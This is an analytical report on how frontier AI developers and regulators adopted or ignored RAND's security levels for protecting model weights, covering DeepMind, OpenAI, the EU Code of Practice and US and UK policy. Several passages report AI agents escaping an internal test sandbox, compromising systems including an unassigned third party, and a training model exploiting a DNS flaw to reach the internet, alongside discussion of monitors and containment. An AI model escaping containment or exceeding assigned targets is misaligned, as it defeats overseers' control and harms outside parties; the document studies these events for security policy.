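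The matching rule could keep security low across the whole field. Two developers might both have models that have reached the SL3 threshold while their security is still at SL2. If both used DeepMind's criterion, each could point to the other's security and declare its own adequate. Both would then be complying with their frameworks without having reached SL3.

DeepMind also loosened the grounds for lowering a recommended level. In version 2.0, it might lower the level if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 dropped the condition about severe risks, and it is now enough that comparable public models have weaker security. DeepMind's reason is that protecting one more model would then bring little benefit. That is true if somebody has already stolen the weaker model or its developer has published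 the weights. But if the weights are still private, a second poorly guarded model adds to the danger.

Developers need a way to coordinate to get out of this position. DeepMind calls for common industry standards without saying who should write or enforce them, and RAND has since examined what the US government and developers could do to strengthen security across the industry. Until such an arrangement exists, DeepMind's security levels are recommendations for what every developer should do, and DeepMind may still do less on the grounds that a competitor's security is weaker.

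## What other developers took from RAND, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind wanted all frontier developers to adopt the security it recommended. By the end of 2025, ten developers besides Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published a safety framework, but none promised security at any of RAND's levels. Most promised to protect model weights, and some described attackers or security measures much like RAND's.

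METR collected the companies' wording on weight security in December 2025, and OpenAI published another document in May 2026. METR quotes only selected passages, so a company marked "no" in the first column of answers may still credit RAND elsewhere in its framework.

| Developer | Text as of | Cites RAND? | Describes comparable attackers? | Names a RAND level? | Adopts RAND's measures for a level? |
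|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, May 2026 | No | Only "external and internal adversaries" | No | No, but overlaps with SL1 to SL3 |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | No | Yes, cybercrime groups and insiders | No | No, but overlaps with SL4 |
| Amazon | December 2025 | No | No | No | No, but has one prominent SL4 measure |
| Meta | December 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | December 2025 | No | Yes, "a motivated non-state actor" | No | No |
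| NVIDIA | December 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Magic | December 2025 | Yes | Yes, non-state and eventually state attackers | No | No, but bases two broad measures on RAND's advice |
| G42 | December 2025 | No | Yes, criminals, terrorists and state-backed groups | No, it has its own levels 1 to 4 | No |
| Cohere | December 2025 | No | Only "insider threats" | No | No, but overlaps with SL1 and SL2 |
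| Naver | December 2025 | No | No | No | No promise on weights |

Of the ten other developers, one cites RAND, four describe attackers comparable to RAND's, and none names a RAND level. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both cite RAND and name its levels by number. None of the twelve has committed to the full list of measures RAND gives for any level.

METR compared three developers' frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025 (METR, 2025). Eleven of the twelve promise to guard model weights, but developers have not converged on RAND's way of grading that protection. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later, so at least eight of those twenty had no framework in METR's 2025 comparison.

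### OpenAI's standards for High and Critical models

OpenAI's beta framework of 2023 had one paragraph on security, while the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has a two-page security appendix. OpenAI now tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat.

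For a High model, OpenAI requires practices under six headings, from threat modelling to audits. Staff must use multi-factor authentication and managed devices, and an on-call team responds to security incidents at any hour. OpenAI also promises to vet its suppliers, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and have third parties check its controls regularly.

Much of OpenAI's list is also in RAND's benchmarks. Multi-factor authentication appears at SL1, rewards for reporting flaws at SL2, and supply chain checks at SL3. But OpenAI's wording is looser than RAND's on the more demanding SL3 measures. RAND requires a second person's approval for sensitive actions, while OpenAI says access to models "may require additional approvals". RAND asks for two independent layers of security, and OpenAI for "multiple defensive barriers". OpenAI's list has no equivalent of RAND's copy-resistant interfaces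 or dedicated storage for weights.

OpenAI applies the same High security standard in all three areas, whereas Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that help with weapons and SL3 for models that speed up AI research. The standard matters most for self-improvement, where it is the only safeguard OpenAI requires at High. OpenAI requires staff to model threats systematically, so it presumably has a list of attackers the standard should stop, but the framework doesn't include it.

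OpenAI doesn't name RAND either, although RAND's final report had been out for almost a year. It describes AI-specific security standards as "nascent" and gives as examples the Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety work and updates to a NIST standard for secure software. In footnotes, OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria and notes that its new reports parallel Anthropic's, so a general reluctance to cite others probably doesn't explain the omission. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies' safety practices, notes that OpenAI doesn't set its controls at a level aligned with SL2, SL3 or SL4.

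OpenAI had no security standard for Critical models. It promised to halt further development until it had specified one. ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this left the response to the most dangerous models undecided. A halt is, on its face, stricter than anything Google DeepMind attaches to SL4, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard, and the framework sets no minimum for what that standard must contain. If OpenAI had named even SL4 as the minimum, outsiders could have compared the eventual standard with it.

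### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI wrote its next document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The new document is a little firmer about weights. OpenAI now cites multi-person approval as an example of its controls on access to unreleased weights. It also lists encryption, limits on how fast staff can query a model's parameters through an interface, screening of employees and contractors, and default restrictions on outgoing traffic. These measures bring OpenAI's published security closer to SL3. But OpenAI sorts most risks into three tiers without saying that models in higher tiers get stronger security, and it again does not mention RAND or any ranking of attackers.

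Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full abilities. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, though no one had told them to target Hugging Face.

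Such an attacker doesn't fit well into RAND's scheme. The agents started inside the company's systems, as an insider does, but also had a hacker's skills. OC3 includes insiders and hackers, but as separate attackers, and all five of RAND's classes describe operations by people.

OpenAI set out its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model, and was arranging its networks so that compromising one component would not be enough to reach the internet. Automated monitors would examine what models did and, where available, their reasoning. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected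 to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

OpenAI does not mention model weights in this account. The changes are meant to contain a model, which only partly overlaps with preventing theft. A monitor that reads a model's actions would not detect an employee copying a file, but isolating a research network makes it harder for either a person or a model to move data out.

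The August changes also tested OpenAI's rule on Critical models. On 7 August the company had determined that Astra, a model in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Some of Astra's training and evaluation continued under what OpenAI called its "strictest level of security safeguards", while many other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

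OpenAI kept its promise to halt only if the August requirements count as a Critical standard. They are specific enough about isolation and monitoring to make a reasonable case that they do. The case is weaker for theft, because OpenAI did not say in August which thieves the safeguards should stop. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step, so its weights are a much more attractive target than those of the models the High standard was written for.

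OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But when OpenAI designated Astra in September, it still linked to Version 2, from April 2025. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify another practice, preparing written safety arguments before a training run may continue. Version 2 still appeared to be the latest published version in mid-November.

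By then OpenAI's practice had moved well beyond the text of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes training clusters with no live internet access. This only partly resembles the isolated network of RAND's SL5, because OpenAI describes sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters, which all depend at least partly on correctly configured software. On 20 September a model in training had used a flaw in how DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, was configured to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

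OpenAI has since used its strongest models to attack its own security boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. This is more direct evidence than a list of controls, and it shows that the earlier defences had gaps. But it concerns research systems, and an offline training cluster does not protect the copies of the weights that serve customers.

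### What security certificates show

Google DeepMind refers to RAND, but OpenAI relies on general security standards. It says its practices align with ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, and by May 2026 it had ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside certifier checks that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls for them and reviews how well they work. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period, often several months to a year. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and a company can follow it without getting a certificate. FedRAMP uses that catalogue to approve cloud services for federal agencies, with stricter controls for more sensitive data.

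A certificate means that an independent assessor has examined the company and signed a report. RAND did not set up a body to award its levels, so a developer that claimed SL3 would be assessing its own security unless it hired someone to check. General standards also cover matters outside RAND's scope. For example, OpenAI lists ISO 27018 and 27701, which deal with personal data and privacy.

But these certificates don't show which thieves the company could stop. Suppose a developer tells its auditor that managers review the list of people with access to the weights every three months. The auditor finds that all four reviews that year took place and reports no exceptions. That report would be accurate even if each review left fifty employees on the list, any of whom a thief could bribe.

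RAND's benchmarks combine standards with security levels by including FedRAMP High in SL4. OpenAI names FedRAMP but doesn't specify a baseline, which would help readers place it on RAND's scale.

Former employees' accounts of OpenAI's security are less reassuring than its certificates. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had raised concerns since before the end of 2022. Some staff had argued that foreign governments could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The sources are anonymous, the charge is unproven, and the complaints are mostly about code and research ideas. This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's weights were easy to steal or that its auditors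 were wrong.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against "insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states". This list is close to a ranking of attackers, which is more than the company includes in its framework. But OpenAI claimed only to invest in protection against states, which is a much weaker claim than being able to stop them.

### Similar attackers and measures, mostly without credit

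Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, is the only one of the ten that credits RAND in the wording METR collected. It says it will base its security measures on RAND's recommendations if its models show proficiency in dangerous areas. The measures would strengthen the protection of weights and code and restrict access within the company, which should make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. Magic doesn't say which RAND level it is aiming for or when theft should become that difficult for states.

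Microsoft comes closer to RAND's scale without naming it. For high-risk models, it promises protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". RAND's title for OC3 is "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", so Microsoft's goal is nearly the same as SL3's. At critical risk, Microsoft expects to need physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, much like RAND's output limits at SL4. It also expects to use "high-trust developer environments" with tamper-resistant workstations and enhanced logging. In May 2024, Google DeepMind used the same name and almost the same description for a level it roughly equated with L4.

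Microsoft probably didn't arrive at all of this independently, but the wording doesn't show whether it borrowed from RAND, from Google DeepMind or from advisers they had in common. Microsoft says high-risk models "will be subject to" the SL3-like protection, but only that the critical measures "will likely include" these examples. It doesn't say which attackers the measures should stop.

G42's scale looks most like RAND's, with four numbered security levels tied to its capability thresholds. The numbers don't line up with RAND's, since G42 already includes state-sponsored groups at its second level. The third level must resist concerted attempts, supported by state programmes, to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets. The fourth must resist the same kind of attempt to steal weights, but its description doesn't mention algorithmic secrets, so in METR's excerpt this "maximum" level has no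 stronger goal than the third. RAND avoids this problem at the top of its scale by separating a state's routine operations from its top-priority ones.

xAI has a single goal. It says its security is already "sufficient" to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. This is a bolder claim than a promise about future models, but a vague one, since a motivated non-state actor could be a student working alone or a crime syndicate with a million dollars. If xAI means all such attackers, its claim covers the outsiders in OC3, though not necessarily insiders. xAI also guards against large-scale distillation of a model's reasoning, which RAND's benchmarks cover from SL3.

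Amazon describes its security measures in more detail than most developers but says very little about the attackers it is defending against. It says the system its AI chips run on provides confidential computing throughout. That is an SL4 measure, and Amazon has an advantage here because it runs its own cloud, but one such measure doesn't amount to SL4. Amazon also says it keeps its encryption keys in a service certified to "FIPS 140-2 Level 3", which is a level in a government standard for cryptographic equipment and is unrelated to RAND's SL3.

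### Published weights and missing commitments

Meta grades its security by how many people can access a model. It limits access to a core research team for high-risk models and to a small number of experts for critical-risk models. Oddly, for critical-risk models Meta promises to prevent theft only as far as is feasible and commercially practicable, a condition it doesn't attach for high-risk models.

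METR quotes Meta as saying that security for moderate-risk models "will depend on the release strategy". This makes sense for a company that has often published its weights, since RAND's levels are of no use after publication. They still matter beforehand, because if someone stole the weights while Meta was testing the model, Meta would lose the chance to withhold it or to remove a dangerous capability before release.

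Cohere and OpenAI both promise special protection for "unreleased" weights. Cohere restricts access to them more tightly than to its other systems, and lists multi-factor authentication, penetration tests and rewards for reporting flaws among its general controls. These controls resemble those in RAND's first two levels, but Cohere doesn't strengthen them as its models become more dangerous. NVIDIA says that before deployment it will "initially" limit access to essential personnel, but doesn't say how long the limit will last or what would replace it.

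METR found provisions on weight security in all twelve companies' frameworks except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company. Naver's framework addresses misuse, including biochemical weapons, and sets conditions for halting deployment, but halting deployment does not protect the weights from theft.

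## RAND's levels in government guidance and the EU Code of Practice, 2024 to 2026

Most developers that wrote their own frameworks avoided RAND's level numbers. Between December 2024 and July 2025, two drafts of the EU Code of Practice would have set SL3 as a common minimum for the leading developers. The final version sets no RAND level, but it mentions RAND's report and lists fairly specific security measures.

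The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drawn up under the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers must give these models and their physical infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't specify what counts as adequate. The code supplies that detail. Signing it is voluntary. Following it is a recognised way for a provider to show that it complies with the Act, though it isn't conclusive proof.

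### How SL3 entered the drafts

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups that wrote the Code. Their first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). In the draft (European Commission, 2024), the chairs called it "light in detail", and it dealt with safety and security in a single measure.

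The next version, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), introduced SL3 on 19 December. Respondents had asked for more concrete measures, so the chairs named a level of security they believed was appropriate and said they expected feedback on it. Signatories would have to protect unreleased weights against insiders and highly motivated, well-resourced non-state attackers, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The draft encouraged signatories that expected attacks by states to meet SL4 or above.

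RAND uses "benchmark" to mean a level's list of measures, as distinct from its goal. Read literally, the second draft therefore called for signatories to follow RAND's list for SL3, which no developer has promised to do in its own framework. But "in line with" is a loose phrase, and the chairs may not have had RAND's distinction in mind.

The draft also set its own list of minimum measures for signatories. Some matched SL3, such as keeping weights on dedicated devices and following the US federal standard NIST SP 800-171. The list also included confidential computing, an SL4 measure, "once available and practical". But it left out several SL3 measures, including a second person's approval for sensitive actions, decoys and two independent layers of security. A signatory would have had to decide what "in line with" meant to know whether it needed these.

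SL3 would have applied to every model with systemic risk, regardless of which dangerous capabilities the provider found in it. That was stricter than Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, which recommended only SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

### From measures to goals in March 2025

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". It kept the list of measures, but mostly as "illustrative examples", so a company could use different defences as long as they stopped the same attackers.

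The chairs said they made the change because of feedback that the security measures were too prescriptive. One respondent to the second draft had objected particularly to detailed requirements for protecting stored weights, and wanted an approach based more on risks and outcomes. But the chairs received 336 survey responses to that draft and didn't say which had persuaded them.

The third draft gave companies more freedom at SL3 but was stricter about SL4. Signatories now had to "advance research on and implement" security in line with at least the SL4 goal if they could reasonably foresee threats from OC4 attackers, a category that includes routine operations by leading states. A company with one of the world's best models would have trouble denying that it could foresee such an operation. Taken literally, the condition would have pushed most leading developers towards SL4, although the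 draft set no deadline.

This was much more than any developer had promised. Even Google DeepMind recommended SL4 only for models that could fully automate AI research.

The third draft also extended the idea of an insider to AI systems, requiring signatories to guard against models that might copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. RAND's scale was built around human attackers and wasn't designed to measure this threat.

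METR used this draft to write an example framework that developers could adapt. The example requires security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", with more for models that pose greater risks. The final Code replaced the draft, so the example does not show that the EU requires SL3. METR (2025) updated the example on 13 August, a month after the final text, and labelled the older version as based on the third draft.

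### The final text of July 2025

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025) dropped both SL3 and SL4. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines its own "Security Goal" by naming the attackers it means to stop.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
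| Attackers to guard against | Well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders | Well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, including AI systems | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the signatory expects |
| Minimum RAND level | SL3 benchmark | SL3 goal or equivalent | None |
| Stronger security against states | SL4 or above encouraged if the signatory expects such attacks | SL4 goal or equivalent if OC4 attacks are foreseeable | No level given |
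| Listed security measures | Required | Mostly examples | Required, but the signatory may substitute others |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited reviewer | Regular, as necessary, given as an example | Regular, as appropriate, if the company lacks the expertise |
| Place of RAND's report | Sets the level | Sets the level | An example of relevant guidance |

Measure 6.1 limits a signatory's freedom to set its own security goal. The goal must cover non-state outsiders and insiders, along with "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects a foreign intelligence service to attack it must include that service. As written, the measure could require more than SL4, because an expected attacker might run a top-priority operation, which SL4 isn't meant to stop.

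The final text doesn't specify how strong a signatory's security must be. For example, a signatory might aim to stop criminal hackers and dishonest employees. That goal could require SL2 if the hacker is a lone professional, or SL3 if the hackers are a crime syndicate. The third draft would have removed this ambiguity by referring to SL3.

Insiders raise a similar problem. Anthropic committed to signing the Code about ten weeks after it narrowed its ASL-3 standard to exclude insiders with access to the weights. Because the standard still covers other employees, Anthropic could say that its goal includes insiders. But the Code also asks signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose of reducing systemic risk, and excluding the people best placed to steal a model is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

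### What signatories must install

The EU gave up the number but got firmer requirements on specific measures. Appendix 4 of the final text lists security objectives, each with at least one measure. Companies must keep a register of every place where they store weights, encrypt the weights, and limit how many people can reach them through interfaces that lack special protection. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors with access. A company that departs from a measure must install an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the choice to the AI Office.

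The final text gives the AI Office something it can check, because a company without a register of its weights has to identify a substitute. Under the third draft, a company that had left out one of the example measures could reply that its other defences met the SL3 goal, which would have been hard to disprove because nobody certifies SL3 compliance.

Appendix 4 includes parts of SL4 but omits parts of SL3, so it doesn't match any one of RAND's levels. The two SL4 measures are periodic tests of employees' integrity and confidential computing "as appropriate". Like the drafts, the appendix doesn't require a second person's approval, decoys or a set number of independent layers, all of which RAND wants at SL3. It also drops the requirement to keep weights on dedicated devices.

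Like the third draft, the appendix addresses AI insiders. Signatories must run models in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to isolate a program from other systems, and must check training data for signs of tampering. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox in July 2026, which shows that the requirement was well chosen but also that sandboxes can fail.

Two other protections got weaker. The third draft covered "associated assets", including algorithmic insights, training data and training code, but the final measures against theft mostly cover the weights themselves. Outside review also became less certain with each version. The final text sets independent validation as an objective "if internal expertise is inadequate". Leading developers employ large security teams and could argue that their expertise is adequate, though even an expert team may be a poor judge of its own work.

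The final Code still cites RAND's report, in Measure 7.3. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must produce a Model Report for the AI Office that explains how its security meets the Security Goal, including how far it follows international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". RAND's is the only guidance named there. The third draft attached NIST and ISO standards to its security measures, but Appendix 4 of the final Code omits them.

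The Code gives RAND's scale official standing as a reference, but a company can satisfy Measure 7.3 by comparing itself with another standard without mentioning RAND. It can also compare itself with SL3 and report that it falls short.

### Who wanted SL3 removed

The final text has no note explaining why SL3 disappeared, although both earlier drafts had explained their changes to the security commitment. But industry clearly wanted a shorter and looser Code. In May 2025 a joint industry statement published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of European internet service providers, asked for a final draft that was "significantly simpler, less prescriptive and in line with the AI Act". Its objections included mandatory outside involvement in risk assessments, complicated reporting and some of the copyright measures. Another response to the third draft described several commitments, including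 the one on security, as lengthy and overlapping.

Given these complaints, pressure for simplification probably helped remove SL3, but they aren't evidence that any particular participant asked for its removal. Around 1,000 participants, including national governments and international observers, were involved in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs may also have had their own reasons to remove SL3. RAND had warned that its benchmarks were not "a compliance regime", and a regulator that adopted SL3 would have had to decide what RAND's broader phrases required of a particular company.

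### The exemption for weaker models

The final text exempts a model from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model because a better one is available for free.

The rule is stricter than the similar one in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework because it requires the better model's weights to be available for download, and a rival's poor security is not enough.

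It is hard to decide when one model is inferior to another. A model might be worse than the best downloadable one at mathematics and programming but better at planning experiments with viruses. If a signatory compared their average scores, it could claim the exemption for a model that would be more useful to a bioterrorist. Elsewhere in the Code, a company that wants lighter checks because its model resembles an older, safe one must normally show that it scores no higher on any of the relevant benchmarks, but the security exemption has no such test. It would be sensible to read "inferior" as meaning inferior in every capability that matters for systemic risk.

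The exemption can also expire during training, if the model surpasses the best downloadable one. The company must have its security in place by then. The Code allows signatories to introduce measures in stages as capabilities grow, but this mainly helps companies that anticipate how capable their models will become.

### Signatories and enforcement

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, while Meta refused, according to the web summary *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon and Cohere also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on weights.

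Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that its security is adequate. Even under the Code, Meta's duty to protect a model would have ended once it published the weights.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

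The Commission can use these powers against a provider whose cybersecurity is inadequate, but it can't penalise one just for failing to reach SL3, since neither the Act nor the final Code requires that level. It would have a stronger case against a signatory that skipped a measure in Appendix 4 without replacing it.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the Commission uses RAND's terms when it asks companies about security, because signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office under confidentiality rules and the Office's questions about them needn't become public. Measure 7.3 gives officials a good opportunity to ask how a company's defences compare with RAND's levels, and asking every company about the same level would make the answers comparable. But a company could reply in terms of ISO 27001 and still be following the Code.

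OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet EU requirements but left RAND out, which suggests that the reference to RAND requires little. OpenAI may say more in its confidential reports to the AI Office.

### The United States

The US government has moved between asking developers for information about security and planning new standards for it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order that had required developers to report how they protected their model weights.

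That order had also led to guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, which published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guidance treats theft as one of the ways a dangerous model can reach people who would misuse it, and advises developers to work out who might steal a model and protect it accordingly. It is voluntary and is organised by objectives and practices, with no numbered security levels. Like the final EU Code, it leaves developers to identify their attackers, but no regulator oversees its use.

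The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 said that data centres for military and intelligence work must be able to resist the most determined and capable states, and called for new technical standards to achieve this. These attackers are essentially RAND's OC5, which would make the goal equivalent to SL5, though the plan doesn't use RAND's number. The standards would cover the government's own use of AI, so a company serving the public from an ordinary commercial data centre would not have to meet them.

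California went further in regulating the companies. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. It must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so a company could describe its security in RAND's terms. SB 53 doesn't mention RAND or set a minimum level of security.

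SB 53 gives developers a reason not to promise a specific security level. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it promises SL3 and an investigator finds that one important measure is missing, it may have to defend that promise in court. A promise of "appropriate" security carries much less risk. Because the law sets no minimum level, it gives developers no opposing incentive to be precise.

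New York's RAISE Act does not adopt RAND's levels, either as first passed or as amended. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

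### The United Kingdom

Britain has relied on voluntary commitments and general guidance. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which it hosted with South Korea, companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. They didn't agree on how strong that protection should be, and the commitments came out just before RAND's final report.

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Its thirteen principles cover AI systems from design to disposal and apply to ordinary business software as well as the most advanced models. The code has no numbered levels to specify how much more security a laboratory training a frontier model needs than a bank using a small model to sort letters.

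## Google's Security Level 2+ and the choice of goals over measures, April 2026

Google DeepMind chose security goals over lists of measures before the EU did, and it kept that approach in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. The new version raised the recommended security from level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+" for the three misuse thresholds, which cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The two thresholds for AI research stayed at levels 3 and 4.

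Google did little to publicize the change. A short note on version 3.1, added to Flynn and colleagues' post about the previous version, announces "Tracked Capability Levels" but doesn't mention Security Level 2+. The new levels are thresholds for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google DeepMind has two and assigns neither a numbered security level. For models that might evade basic oversight, for instance, it only has to judge that its security is adequate.

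### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google DeepMind takes RAND's SL2 as the baseline for Security Level 2+ and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". It gives six examples of what these measures "may include".

| Google's example for 2+ | Closest measure in RAND's summary lists | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated insider risk teams | Insider threat programme | SL3 |
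| Background checks and ID verification for staff with sensitive access | No separate entry, but they would fit in an insider threat programme | SL3 |
| Attacks by testers who imitate well-resourced groups | Attacks by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to designs and code | SL3 |
| Active searches for intruders, and incident response at any hour | Qualified staff always available; frequent checks for signs of a break-in | SL2 and SL3 |
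| Sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs | Strict lists of approved software, "especially for sandboxes" | SL4 |
| Checks of training data for tampering | None, because RAND covers only theft | None |

The first three examples come close to SL3, although Google doesn't say that its testers come from outside the company or see its code. Google does say the testers may imitate "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups, which are patient, skilled intruders, often backed by a state. That would be a harder test than SL3 requires.

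The last two examples have little to do with RAND's SL3, but like the background checks, they closely resemble requirements in the EU Code of Practice, which Google had committed to signing. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin less than four months after version 3.1 came out. Google doesn't say that the Code shaped Security Level 2+. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article by a member of GovAI's team, points out that Google has no separate compliance document like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so its safety framework also has to serve as one.

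### What it leaves to level 3

The most important omission from 2+ is a rule against one person accessing the weights alone. In a footnote, Google DeepMind says level 3 may add measures to "prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure, and prevent data exfiltration". A company could therefore meet 2+ even if some of its engineers can copy the weights without anyone's approval.

Sella Nevo's example of fifty employees, each 98 per cent reliable, gives a sense of how much this matters. Halving the doubt about each of them, as background checks and an insider risk team might, cuts the chance of a leak from about 64 to about 40 per cent. Now suppose the company skips the vetting and requires a second reader's approval for any copy. A leak then takes two unreliable employees, and the chance that the fifty include at least two is

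$$1 - 0.98^{50} - 50 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{49} \approx 0.26.$$

With both precautions it is about 9 per cent, though these figures are only illustrative. The 26 per cent could be too high, because two dishonest employees would have to find each other, or too low, because an honest colleague might approve a request without reading it. Still, the two precautions work best together, and 2+ requires only one of them.

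Google's examples also leave out four items that RAND lists at SL3: decoys, dedicated devices for storing weights, two independent layers of security, and suppliers whose security matches the company's own. Google does name hardened interfaces to unreleased weights as an important precaution for models that reach a misuse threshold, which covers part of RAND's advice on making weights hard to copy. Google may well have the measures its examples omit, since it says its security often exceeds what it recommends.

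The goals of 2+ and level 3 are hard to distinguish, since both levels are meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. One difference is that RAND's definition of SL3 includes a rough standard of success ("can likely thwart"), while Google says only that the extra measures "address risks" from these attackers. The other difference is the set of measures that Google reserves for level 3. So although Google says its levels stand for goals, it relies on measures to tell these two apart.

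Google's stated reasons don't explain the increase from level 2 to 2+ either, because Google DeepMind gave the same reasons for level 2 in September 2025. For CBRN weapons, it still argues that the likely users are less capable than OC3 thieves, although 2+ is aimed at attackers very similar to OC3. For cyberattacks, it still says that a higher level is probably not worth the harm to innovation, but it now means a level above 2+ instead of above 2.

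The new level partly addresses the objection that a capable gang could steal a model and pass it on to terrorists. That would have been a good reason for the change, but Google doesn't give it.

### Goals and principles without the benchmarks

When Google adopted RAND's levels in version 2.0 of the framework, in February 2025, Google DeepMind explained in the main text that it meant RAND's "security principles" and not the benchmarks, "i.e. concrete measures". In version 3.0 it moved the explanation to a footnote and changed "security principles" to "security goals and principles". Version 3.1 repeats that footnote word for word.

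Meanwhile, the framework has become vaguer about the level 2 baseline. A footnote in version 3.0 listed things that level 2 might include, such as physical security, secure storage, vulnerability management and the detection of malicious activity, but Google DeepMind dropped the list in version 3.1. The framework now describes the additions that make up the "plus", but it describes level 2 itself only by reference to RAND, whose measures Google DeepMind has set aside.

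Google defends the footnote by quoting RAND's disclaimer about compliance regimes, where RAND adds that the benchmarks should inform security teams' decisions "rather than supersede them". Google quotes the passage fairly, because RAND also says that companies must adjust its recommendations to each system's circumstances.

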